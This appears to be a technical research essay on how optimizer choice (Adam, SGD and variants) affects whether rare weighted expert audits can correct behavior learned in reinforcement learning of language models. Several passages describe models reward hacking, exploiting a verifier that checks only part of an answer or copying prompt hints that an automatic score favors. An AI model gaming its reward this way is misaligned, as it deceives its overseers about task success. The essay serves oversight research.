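The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. Most runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares them with one another, so it needs no critic network:

```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
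```

The mathematics runs made two passes over 35,000 problems, with 256 prompts per step and four responses per prompt, for about 270 steps. Besides AdamW and SGD, they tested SGD with momentum, which omits Adam's division by √v, and RMSProp, which divides by √v without using momentum. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, with answers limited to about 3,000 tokens (as in training) or 8,000.

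| Model, answer limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3K | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8K | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3K | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8K | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3K | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8K | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

RMSProp beat AdamW in all six rows and had the highest score in four of them. These runs therefore give no evidence that dividing by √v is harmful, though they show that training can work without it.

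SGD beat AdamW most clearly in programming. Qwen3-1.7B solved 8.7 percentage points more problems on the first try with SGD than with AdamW, averaged over four benchmarks. With ten tries per problem the lead was only 1.6 points, so the AdamW model could solve nearly as many problems, but less reliably. In a longer run of 500 steps, on puzzles that get harder as the model improves, SGD scored slightly lower (56.5 against 57.1, and 63.0 against 64.5 with longer answers). Results with PPO were also close. SGD saved 15.7 GB of memory on the smallest model because it stores neither m nor v.

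### How far the scores can be trusted

Two of the six mathematics benchmarks are the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year. One AIME problem changes the six-benchmark average by 0.56 points, more than SGD's lead of 0.2 points on Qwen3-8B. Random variation in the sampled answers gives each average a standard error of up to about 2.4 points, and Mukherjee and colleagues do not report how much scores vary across repeated training runs.

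The poor score for SGD with momentum (47.1) comes entirely from AIME. Without those 60 problems, SGD with momentum scores 59.8 and plain SGD scores 58.6. With the 8,000-token limit, the same model's AIME scores rose from 23.3 and 20.0 to 60.0 and 53.3, so its answers may have been too long for the shorter limit.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tuned the optimizers unevenly, trying five learning rates for SGD, three for SGD with momentum, two for RMSProp and only one, 10⁻⁶, for AdamW. SGD did about equally well at 0.1 and 1, did worse at 0.01 and crashed at 10. RMSProp's consistent lead over AdamW could mean that momentum hurts, or it could result only from trying a second learning rate for RMSProp.

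Testing an optimizer at only one learning rate can make it look worse than it is. In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated household tasks that gave a reward only at the end. In one setup, raising AdamW's rate from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ brought a 3-billion-parameter model to 75% success at step 40 instead of step 65, and nearly closed the gap to Muon. In another setup, with a smaller model, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ reduced success to almost zero. Muon's advantage over AdamW disappeared when Ruan and colleagues gave both the same step size. With GRPO, however, 10⁻⁶ was the best AdamW rate they tested, so Mukherjee and colleagues may have chosen a good rate.

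Differences between tuned optimizers are also small in other comparisons. According to *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), AdamW and Muon perform comparably in mathematics with verifiable rewards, though at different learning rates. In *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, Adam's success with large weights on the gradient depended on the learning rate. The full correction failed in every run of the transformer test at one learning rate, but succeeded in seven of ten runs at about a third of that rate and in all ten at a tenth of it.

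SGD therefore probably performs about as well as AdamW for training models of up to 8 billion parameters with automatic rewards. The evidence that SGD is better is weak, except perhaps in programming, where the evidence comes from one model and one AdamW learning rate.

### The spread of √v

To explain why SGD suffices, Mukherjee and colleagues measured √v for 430 million parameters of Qwen3-1.7B at step 50. Its standard deviation across those parameters was 2.29 × 10⁻⁷ in reinforcement learning and 5.11 × 10⁻⁶ in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers. If √v is nearly the same for all parameters, Adam divides all their steps by nearly the same number, and a single learning rate would work as well.

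The 22-fold difference doesn't establish that. Making every gradient 22 times smaller would also make the standard deviation 22 times smaller, but Adam's steps would stay the same as long as ε is negligible. The relevant measure is how much √v varies relative to its typical size. In a programming run, Mukherjee and colleagues computed the factor by which AdamW multiplies each parameter's m, which is the learning rate divided by √v + ε. It ranged from about 0.1 to 100, with most values between 1 and 10. The maximum possible value is 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁸, or 100, which a parameter reaches when its gradients are far smaller than ε. So AdamW was still scaling the updates of different parameters very differently, while SGD did well with the same learning rate for all of them.

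This measurement doesn't show how much Adam damps a rare signal, because it compares different parameters at one moment, while the damping after an audit depends on how one parameter's gradient changes over time. Even if √v were exactly 10⁻⁷ for every parameter, an audited gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would still be 200 times the routine size, and Adam would still limit the resulting update.

### Why SGD changes so few weights

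The optimizers differed far more in how many weights they changed than in their scores. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as changed if it ended more than about 10⁻⁵ from its starting value:

| Run | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 8.7% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 8.9% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 8.0% | 0.06% | – | – |
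| Qwen3-1.7B, puzzles | 13.3% | 0.16% | – | – |

For Qwen3-8B, 0.01% is about 800,000 weights, spread over all layers. The two methods that divide by √v changed many more weights than the two that don't, which supports the explanation by Mukherjee and colleagues. Dividing by √v enlarges the steps of parameters with small gradients, and rounding would otherwise erase those steps.

The models store weights in a 16-bit format that rounds a weight near 0.02 to increments of about 0.00012. A typical full AdamW step equals the learning rate, 10⁻⁶, so a weight needs about 120 steps in the same direction to move one increment. SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 moves a parameter with gradients of 10⁻⁶ by only 10⁻⁷ per step, so it needs about 1,200 steps, more than four times the length of the mathematics runs. A weight that starts near a rounding boundary changes sooner. The training program keeps a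 more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps add up.

SGD changed few weights but scored similarly to Adam, so its sparse changes do not prove that it learned less. They do suggest a risk for audits, because if an expert's correction requires small changes to many weights, SGD may accumulate those changes in the precise copy of the weights without changing the rounded weights that produce the model's answers.

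### Momentum and noise

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared the direction of the momentum m with that of the next gradient. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. They attribute the low value to the changing policy, which makes old gradients misleading.

Noise alone could produce nearly the same value. Let R be the squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of the true gradient. With beta1 = 0.9, m averages out noise about as well as 19 equally weighted gradients would, so if the true gradient never changes,

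```
cosine similarity ≈ 1 / √( (1 + R)·(1 + R/19) )
```

If the noise is 20 times as long as the true gradient, R is 400 and the similarity is about 0.01. A similarity near zero therefore doesn't show that m points the wrong way. It also doesn't show that m would lose an audited gradient, because momentum in SGD spreads a gradient over many steps without changing its total effect. Rare audits would add noise and lower the similarity further, even while m contained the correction.

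A direct reply took up this point in October 2026. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, analyze a simplified model with one prompt and a fixed list of responses. With exact gradients, they prove that more momentum speeds up training until it causes overshooting. With B sampled responses per step and a small learning rate α, the two relevant quantities are

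```
average gain from momentum       ~  α · beta1/(1 − beta1)
random difference between runs   ~  √(α/B)
```

If beta1 stays fixed while α shrinks, the gain shrinks faster than the noise, and in the limit the run with momentum does better only half the time. Holding α/(1 − beta1) constant instead preserves the gain. In simulations with ten responses and a learning rate of 1/4096, the average gain was 0.05 standard deviations at beta1 = 0.9 and 3.8 at beta1 = 0.999.

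Wang and colleagues then trained language models with three random seeds per setting and tested them on 1,000 held-out problems, with eight answers to each. On Qwen2.5-32B with AdamW, accuracy was 44.2% without momentum, 44.3% at beta1 = 0.9 and 46.1% at beta1 = 1 − 10⁻⁹. The near-identical results without momentum and at 0.9 support Mukherjee and colleagues, who had found no consistent benefit from momentum at the usual setting. The higher accuracy at 1 − 10⁻⁹ shows that their conclusion doesn't extend to every setting. On a 4-billion-parameter model, a much larger beta1 also helped both SGD and AdamW. Wang and colleagues compared momentum settings within each optimizer and did not compare SGD with AdamW, so these experiments don't replicate the main result.

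Such a long memory would treat audits unequally. With beta1 that close to one, m is effectively the plain average of all gradients so far. Under SGD, the total push from a gradient at step s of a 150-step run is its normal push multiplied by

```
1/s + 1/(s + 1) + … + 1/150
```

This factor is 2.8 for an audit at step 10 and 0.08 for one at step 140. It averages 1 over the run, but an expert who objected to a behavior that appeared late in training would have almost no influence on the finished model.

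### Settings in other training reports

*MiniMax-M1* also reports that successive gradients were only weakly correlated. It cites this and the wide range of gradient sizes as the reason for lowering both beta2 and ε. The weak correlation is a plausible reason for a short memory window, since old gradients then carry little information about current ones. But with a short window, rare audits lose most of their influence unless each batch contains several.

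The range of gradient sizes is a reason to doubt that SGD would work for this model. SGD would need a learning rate of at least 10⁸ to move a parameter with a typical gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ or less by 10⁻⁶ per step. At that rate, a parameter with one of the largest gradients, around 10⁻⁵, would move by 1,000, so no single learning rate suits both. In the Qwen3 programming run, by contrast, most values of √v lay between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. But MiniMax did not report testing SGD, and the parameters with tiny gradients may matter little to the result.

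In MiniMax's training, clipping also removed a rare signal before it reached the optimizer. Words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark a turn in the model's reasoning, were rare and had low probabilities. Their likelihood ratios rose so quickly that PPO-style clipping dropped them after the first of 16 updates on a batch. MiniMax replaced this clipping with a method that limits the ratio but keeps every token's gradient. A similar rule for audits would keep the expert's correction in every update, at a reduced weight.

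In pretraining, where a model learns to predict existing text, developers mostly choose Adam's settings for stability. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, attribute the common choice of beta2 = 0.95 to evidence that it reduces loss spikes. They recommend setting beta1 equal to beta2, and found that ε hardly mattered in their setup, unlike in MiniMax's. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, describes a pilot on 25 billion tokens in which the gradient's length fluctuated less from step to step with a mix of AdamW and Muon than with AdamW alone (0.077 against 0.191), so the developers adopted the mix. Neither choice addresses whether a rare, informative gradient keeps its influence.

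Pretraining also shows how unusual the reinforcement learning result is. After tuning each method on a 160-million-parameter model, Orvieto and Gower measured these perplexities (lower is better):

| Optimizer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Adam | 21.9 |
| RMSProp | 27.0 |
| SGD, clipping each parameter's step | 33.4 |
| SGD, clipping the whole gradient | 37.8 |
| SGD | 53.6 |

*Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) found a similar gap in a 130-million-parameter model. Adam reached a loss of about 3.1 and SGD 5.05 or more, but a modified SGD reached about 3.25. Batch size also affects the gap. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) notes that tuning beta1 and beta2 at batch sizes near one improves Adam and brings it closer to SGD.

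Adam's advantage on rare words may explain part of the contrast. Pretraining text contains many words that the model assigns low probability and must learn to predict. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text, so it already assigns most of the words high probability.

### What changes when most outputs have no reward

Mukherjee and colleagues gave every output a reward score. If the only rewards came from experts who scored 1% of outputs, about 96% of the groups of four would have no scored output. All four rewards in those groups would be zero, so the groups would contribute no reward gradient.

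In the remaining groups, GRPO would cancel the audit weight before the gradient reached any optimizer. Suppose one response in a group of four receives an expert score of 1 and the other three count as zero. The advantages are 1.73 for the audited response and −0.58 for each of the others. Multiplying the expert's score by 100 also multiplies the group's standard deviation by 100, so the advantages stay the same. SGD can't restore the lost weight, so developers would have to drop the division by the standard deviation or apply the audit weight after it.

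Applying the weight afterwards could make AdamW and SGD differ more with audits than they did without them. GRPO's advantages normally add up to zero within each group. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) examines rules that break this balance, for example by counting successes more than failures. The imbalance gives all rarely sampled tokens a small gradient in the same direction. SGD barely moves them, but Adam divides by the size of the gradient and moves them all by the same step, which raises or lowers all their probabilities at once. A large audit weight without a matching baseline could create such an imbalance.

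If the comparison were repeated with a 1% audit rate, each step of 1,024 responses would contain about ten audits, so the run might not test Adam's response to isolated spikes. It would mostly test how well each optimizer handles noise, whose variance would be about 100 times higher than with a reward on every response. Studying isolated spikes would require much smaller batches or much rarer audits, and more than one run per optimizer.

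They would also need a different test. The benchmarks measured whether answers were correct, which the automatic rewards had already trained the models for, so an optimizer that ignored the experts could score just as well.

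## A training run with one percent of outputs audited, under different optimizers

Suppose an automatic score slightly favors answers that copy a hint from the prompt, whether or not the hint is right, and experts object to this habit. One parameter controls how often the model copies, and each training step uses one output. On 99% of steps, only the automatic score is available, and the parameter's gradient is −1, which strengthens the habit. On the other 1%, an expert audits the output, and the expert's gradient of +2 is multiplied by an audit weight of 100 to give +200. The average gradient is 0.01 · 200 − 0.99 · 1 = +1.01, so a long run should weaken the habit.

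This run uses the gradients from the earlier single-audit example, but audits now recur at random. The figures are original calculations and have not been checked by simulation. The calculations assume that beta1 is 0.9, that ε is negligible unless stated, and that neither gradient depends on the parameter's value.

### Drift under each optimizer

The table gives distances in multiples of the learning rate. Positive distances weaken the habit and negative ones strengthen it. The last column is the audits' average pull per step divided by the routine pull, which is the routine gradient's average contribution per step. This ratio should be 2.02. If it is below 1, the parameter moves the wrong way.

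| Method | Push per audit | Routine pull | Drift per step | Audit pull / routine pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 200 | −0.99 | +1.01 | 2.0 |
| Adam, beta2 = 0.999 | 9.7 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 1.9 |
| Adam, beta2 = 0.95 | 5.2 | −0.32 | −0.27 | 0.16 |
| Sign descent | 1 | −0.99 | −0.98 | 0.01 |
| AMSGrad, beta2 = 0.999 | 7.5 | −0.04 | +0.04 | 2.0 |
| AMSGrad, beta2 = 0.95 | 2.6 | −0.013 | +0.013 | 2.0 |
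| ADOPT without clipping, beta2 = 0.999 | 10 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 2.0 |
| ADOPT without clipping, beta2 = 0.95 | 64 | −0.32 | +0.32 | 2.0 |

SGD's drift is 20 times larger than Adam's at beta2 = 0.999 because their updates differ in scale. Adam divides the gradient by about 20, the square root of the average squared gradient, before multiplying by the learning rate, and SGD does not. The last column is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the learning rate.

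With beta2 = 0.999, the audits lose about 5% of their pull, as the 1/(2N) rule predicts, and still win comfortably.

With beta2 = 0.95, an isolated audit moves the parameter by at most 5.8 learning rates. Overlap with other recent audits lowers the average to 5.2, or about 0.05 per training step. The routine gradient moves the parameter six times as far per step in the opposite direction, because v returns to near its usual value about 150 steps after an audit, and routine steps are then nearly full length. Most of the movement toward copying happens during long gaps between audits. About one gap in twenty lasts 300 steps or more. In 300 steps without an audit, the parameter moves about 177 learning rates toward more copying, which takes about 30 audits to undo.

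Sign descent gives every gradient one vote, so the routine gradient wins 99 votes to 1.

AMSGrad keeps the largest value v has reached. Its rows show the drift after 100,000 steps. By then, a chance cluster of audits has probably raised the divisor to about 27 with the long window and 75 with the short one. The parameter drifts in the right direction because every gradient now gets the same divisor. Bigger clusters slow it further, but v can never exceed 200², so the drift never falls below 0.005.

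ADOPT keeps the true ratio because its divisor excludes the current gradient. At beta2 = 0.95, its drift is the largest in the table apart from SGD's, but it is very uneven. About a fifth of audits arrive when v has fallen below 2, and each of these moves the parameter by more than 140 times the learning rate. Momentum spreads this movement over several steps, but the first step can still be 20 times the learning rate.

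### Audits per window

The two Adam rows differ only in beta2, which changes the number of audits per memory window from 10 to 0.2. Values in between show where the direction changes:

| beta2 | Audits per window | Audit pull / routine pull | Drift per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.06 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.07 | +0.005 |
| 0.995 | 2 | 1.5 | +0.03 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 1.9 | +0.05 |

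The break-even point is about one audit per window, because the experts' true pull is twice the routine pull and audits at that rate lose about half of their pull. If the experts' true pull were only a tenth larger than the routine pull, breaking even would take about five audits per window.

Common values of beta2 fall on both sides of the break-even point. Heilman and Mohanty list the published settings of several language models. BERT, an older model, used 0.999, while GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used 0.95. Those settings are for pretraining, which has no audits, but a developer who kept 0.95 for a run with one audit per 100 steps would be well below the break-even point.

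Two features of real training change these results. The first is noise in the routine gradient, which keeps v from falling as far between audits. If the routine gradient has a standard deviation of 10 around its average of −1, the ratio at beta2 = 0.95 rises from 0.16 to roughly 0.7. With a standard deviation of 30, it is roughly 1.4, and Adam moves in the right direction. Policy gradients are often noisier than that relative to their average, so the −0.27 in the table is close to a worst case. Some bias remains, though, and even at a standard deviation of 30 the audits lose about a third of their pull.

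The length of the run also limits how many audits Adam can average over. The mathematics runs by Mukherjee and colleagues lasted about 270 steps, much shorter than the 1,000-step window that beta2 = 0.999 provides. In a run that short, Adam's bias correction makes v roughly the plain average of all squared gradients so far. With one output per step, that average would include only two or three audits, and raising beta2 wouldn't add any. Only more audits would help.

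### Many audits in each batch

Larger batches help in the copying example, as they do in the theorem by Dereich and colleagues:

| Outputs per step | Audits per step | Drift, beta2 = 0.95 | Drift, beta2 = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.27 | +0.05 |
| 10 | 0.1 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| 100 | 1 | +0.43 | +0.45 |

With one audit per step, the choice of beta2 hardly matters. The same number of expert audits can have opposite effects, depending on how many outputs each step contains. A thousand audits could cover 100,000 steps of one output each or 1,000 steps of 100 outputs each. At beta2 = 0.95, the first run ends about 27,000 learning rates closer to constant copying, and the second ends about 430 learning rates further from it.

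Saving up audits and using ten of them in a single small step wouldn't have this benefit. It would make the spikes larger and rarer, and the cap on the push doesn't depend on their size.

The closest published experiment falls well inside the safe range. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to do arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer that was right 30% of the time. The automatic score was half an estimate of correctness and half a bonus for copying the suggestion. A program that checked the final answer played the part of the expert. Each run used 25,600 responses, and the table gives averages over three runs:

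| Reward | Final accuracy | Average accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic score only | 31.8% | 40.6% |
| Automatic score, replaced by the check for 5% of responses, no weighting | 32.0% | 42.3% |
| Check on 5% of responses, weighted by 20, no automatic score | 97.5% | 90.1% |
| Automatic score plus a correction on 5% of responses, weighted by 20 | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| Check on every response | 98.2% | 96.7% |

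The second and fourth rows use the same automatic score and about the same number of checks. They differ mainly in the audit weight, which determined whether the model learned arithmetic or copying. Wang used AdamW with beta2 = 0.95 throughout, so AdamW didn't cancel the weight here, probably because of the batch size. Each step used 128 responses, about 6.4 of which were checked, so a 20-step window contained about 128 checks. By the 1/(2N) rule, the checks would lose less than half a percent of their influence.

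The third row is weaker evidence about the weight. The checks supplied the whole gradient apart from a small penalty for drifting from the original model, so Adam would have taken nearly the same steps with a weight of 1.

The experiment also supports using a good automatic score. Learning was faster with the corrected score than with the checks alone, and faster still when the score was recalibrated during training, which gave an average accuracy of 94.9%. The variance formula for corrected scores predicts this order. For Adam, a better score also makes the spikes smaller.

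### Unequal audit rates

Expert audits are most useful where the automatic score is least reliable, so it makes sense to audit some kinds of output more often and weight each kind to keep the average gradient correct. But if each audit's effect on the update is capped, the weights no longer matter, and each kind of output influences training roughly in proportion to how often experts audit it.

Suppose half of a model's outputs are code and half are essays. Experts audit 1% of the code and 0.1% of the essays, so the audit weights are 100 and 1,000. Before weighting, each code audit gives a shared parameter a gradient of +2, and each essay audit gives it a gradient of −3. Unaudited outputs contribute no gradient. The essays should outweigh the code by 1.5 to 1, as they do under SGD.

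Under Adam with beta2 = 0.95, a single code or essay audit moves the parameter by at most 5.8 times the learning rate. Code audits are ten times as common, so code outweighs essays by about nine to one. With beta2 = 0.999, code still outweighs essays by about 1.8 to 1, even though a window contains 5.5 audits in total. On average, only half an audit per window comes from an essay, so the rare, very large essay gradients lose much of their effect. The number of audits per window is therefore a safe guide only if it is high enough for each kind of output separately.

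This failure would be hard to notice because the loss and the gradient's size would look normal, and the model would improve by the standards that experts apply to code. The developers would see it only if they scored essays separately. Raising the essays' weight wouldn't help, since the cap would cancel the increase. The developers would have to audit more essays, or process enough outputs per step that every window contains several essay audits.

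Wang also tested unequal checking rates. One method sorted responses into 30 groups by number of operations and automatic score, then checked each group at a rate between 1% and 100%, proportional to the estimated size of the score's errors. With an average rate of 5%, it reached 98.2% accuracy, the same as checking every response. This is reassuring about large batches. An even split of the checks would still have given each group about four per window.

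### Late audits and a falling learning rate

Most training schedules lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, and every push on the weights shrinks with it. If the rate falls linearly to zero and audits are otherwise equally effective, the first tenth of the audits supplies 19% of their total push and the last tenth supplies 1%. Some schedules stop above zero, as with GPT-3 and Llama 2, which ended at a tenth of their peak learning rate. An audit at the end of those runs would have counted a tenth as much as one at the peak.

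A falling learning rate doesn't reverse the direction of training in the copying example, because it shrinks the effects of audits and routine rewards equally. But it causes problems with habits that the model picks up late. If copying first appears in the last tenth of the run, only the audits in that tenth can penalize it, and they have the least effect because the learning rate is lowest then.

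SGD has the same problem, but a developer using it can give late audits a larger weight, although this brings back the noise that the falling learning rate was meant to remove. Under Adam with few audits, an isolated late audit already produces nearly the largest update that the learning rate allows, so a larger weight adds almost nothing. The developer would instead have to keep the learning rate up for longer, or continue auditing after the main run and then train again at a higher rate.

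### What each remedy costs

Under SGD, the average drift always points in the experts' direction, but it takes hundreds of steps to match the random spread. After t steps in the copying example, the drift is 1.01·t and the spread is about 20·√t. The two are equal after about 400 steps, when the run has had about four audits. The drift reaches twice the spread only after about 1,600 steps and 16 audits. If a developer lowered SGD's learning rate about 20-fold, so that each audit moved the parameter no further than under Adam with beta2 = 0.999, SGD would drift at almost the same speed as Adam. With ten audits per window, Adam has little advantage over SGD for this one parameter. The reason to use Adam is that other parameters may have gradients thousands of times smaller and need a different learning rate.

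If the run is long enough, raising beta2 is the obvious first change, even though it slows recovery from spikes. At beta2 = 0.9999, the averaging window is 10,000 steps, which is longer than many reinforcement learning runs.

A large ε can also keep the parameter moving in the direction the audits favor at beta2 = 0.95, but it has to be very large. An ε of 20 makes the audits' pull about equal to that of the routine gradients. An ε of 100 raises the ratio to 1.6, but Adam is then close to SGD with momentum. These values suit a parameter with routine gradients of size 1 and would almost stop one with gradients of size 0.0001 from moving. Reddi and colleagues object more generally that matching ε and the decay rates to the problem would typically require separate settings for every parameter, which defeats the purpose of an adaptive method.

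AMSGrad is safe but slow. Its speed depends on the worst cluster of audits so far. Audits cluster by chance, so two runs with identical settings could learn from the experts at noticeably different rates.

ADOPT looks best in theory only without the clipping limit of t^(1/4) at step t that Taniguchi and colleagues recommend. With beta2 = 0.95, the audits outweigh the routine gradient only once the limit exceeds about 60, which takes around 13 million steps. Before that, clipped ADOPT moves the parameter toward more copying, as Adam does. With beta2 = 0.999, a limit of about 5 is enough, and the limit passes that value after about 650 steps. So the developer still has to choose a long window with ADOPT, at least if stability requires clipping.

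Larger batches are the only remedy here that reduces both the noise and the bias. For a fixed number of expert judgments, taking fewer steps with larger batches seems better, provided that the developer can raise the learning rate enough to compensate.

### Applying the correction outside Adam

Developers could also keep the audits out of the optimizer. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained Qwen2-0.5B, another small language model, to replace a string of digits according to a rule. The automatic verifier checked only the last two of the answer's 12 digits, and every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. GRPO with AdamW raised the share of accepted answers from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

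In the corrected runs, the program audited accepted answers at random and weighted each result by one over the audit rate. It used these results to estimate the direction in which wrong but accepted answers become more likely, then removed the part of that direction that would change how often the verifier accepts an answer. Finally, it took the ordinary AdamW step and added a second step, at least as long as the first, in the opposite direction to the part that remained.

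| Share of accepted answers audited | Correct answers after training | Wrong but accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO alone) | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |

The runs at 25% used 72 audits on average, compared with 293 at 100%. The differences in results between audit rates mean little, because each row has five runs and the standard deviations among the corrected runs are 2 to 5 points.

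The second step bypasses Adam's second moment, so the routine gradient can't shrink it, and an audit can't slow the routine steps that follow. But this doesn't restore the audit weight. The program fixes the length of the second step in advance, so a common factor of 1/p cancels, and a step with no audited error gets no correction. Moya and colleagues used 16 responses per step. At a 1% audit rate, at most 15% of those steps would contain an audit, and an extra step about as long as the ordinary one could hardly make up for the steps without one. For the correction to work with rare audits, its length would have to grow with the weight, which would bring back the large jumps that Adam prevents.

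Moya and colleagues warn that low audit rates make the estimated direction noisy, so a single correction may fail to reduce errors. They also say their guarantees don't cover Adam or gradient clipping.

### An experiment that would test the table

Neither experiment compared optimizers. A brief search found no study that varies both the audit rate and the optimizer, though one may exist. The predictions from the copying example could be tested on a small language model with little compute. Wang's arithmetic task suits this test because a program can score every answer and copying is easy to count.

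The main difficulty is making audits rare enough. With 128 responses per step, even a 1% audit rate gives about 26 audits per window at beta2 = 0.95, so the choice of optimizer should hardly matter. A test could instead use 16 responses per step and an audit rate of one in 1,600, or one audit every 100 steps. Over 20,000 steps, that would give about 200 audits from 320,000 responses, about 12 times as many responses as in one of Wang's runs.

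The runs would test AdamW at beta2 = 0.95 and 0.999, SGD, AMSGrad, and ADOPT with and without clipping, each at several audit rates. Each optimizer would need its own learning-rate search and several random seeds. If the calculation is right, AdamW's results should depend mainly on the number of audits per window and much less on the audit rate. One audit per ten steps at beta2 = 0.95 and one per 500 steps at beta2 = 0.999 both give two audits per window, so the audits should lose a similar share of their effect in both runs, although the first has 50 times as many. At 0.2 audits per window, AdamW should end up copying more than SGD with the same audits, unless noise in the routine gradient prevents this.

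A run with rare audits could also fail just because it gets less information. One control would audit every response but add random spikes as large and as frequent as the weighted audits, half of them positive and half negative. These spikes would enlarge v without correcting anything, so the control would show how much of the failure comes from noise and slow steps. If the run with rare audits did even worse, the difference would point to the bias against rare, one-sided gradients.

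A second control, with every response audited and no spikes, would show whether the model can learn the task from such rewards, which it might not. In another of Wang's experiments, an agent saw a series of early cues and had to combine two or three of them to make the right choice later. PPO with Adam learned nothing useful from final outcomes, even when it received the true outcome of every episode. It nearly solved the task when it received the true outcome for only 10% of episodes, plus the hidden facts behind the outcome for 25%. In a case like that, switching from Adam to SGD wouldn't help, because the experts' scores don't show which part of the model's behavior to change.
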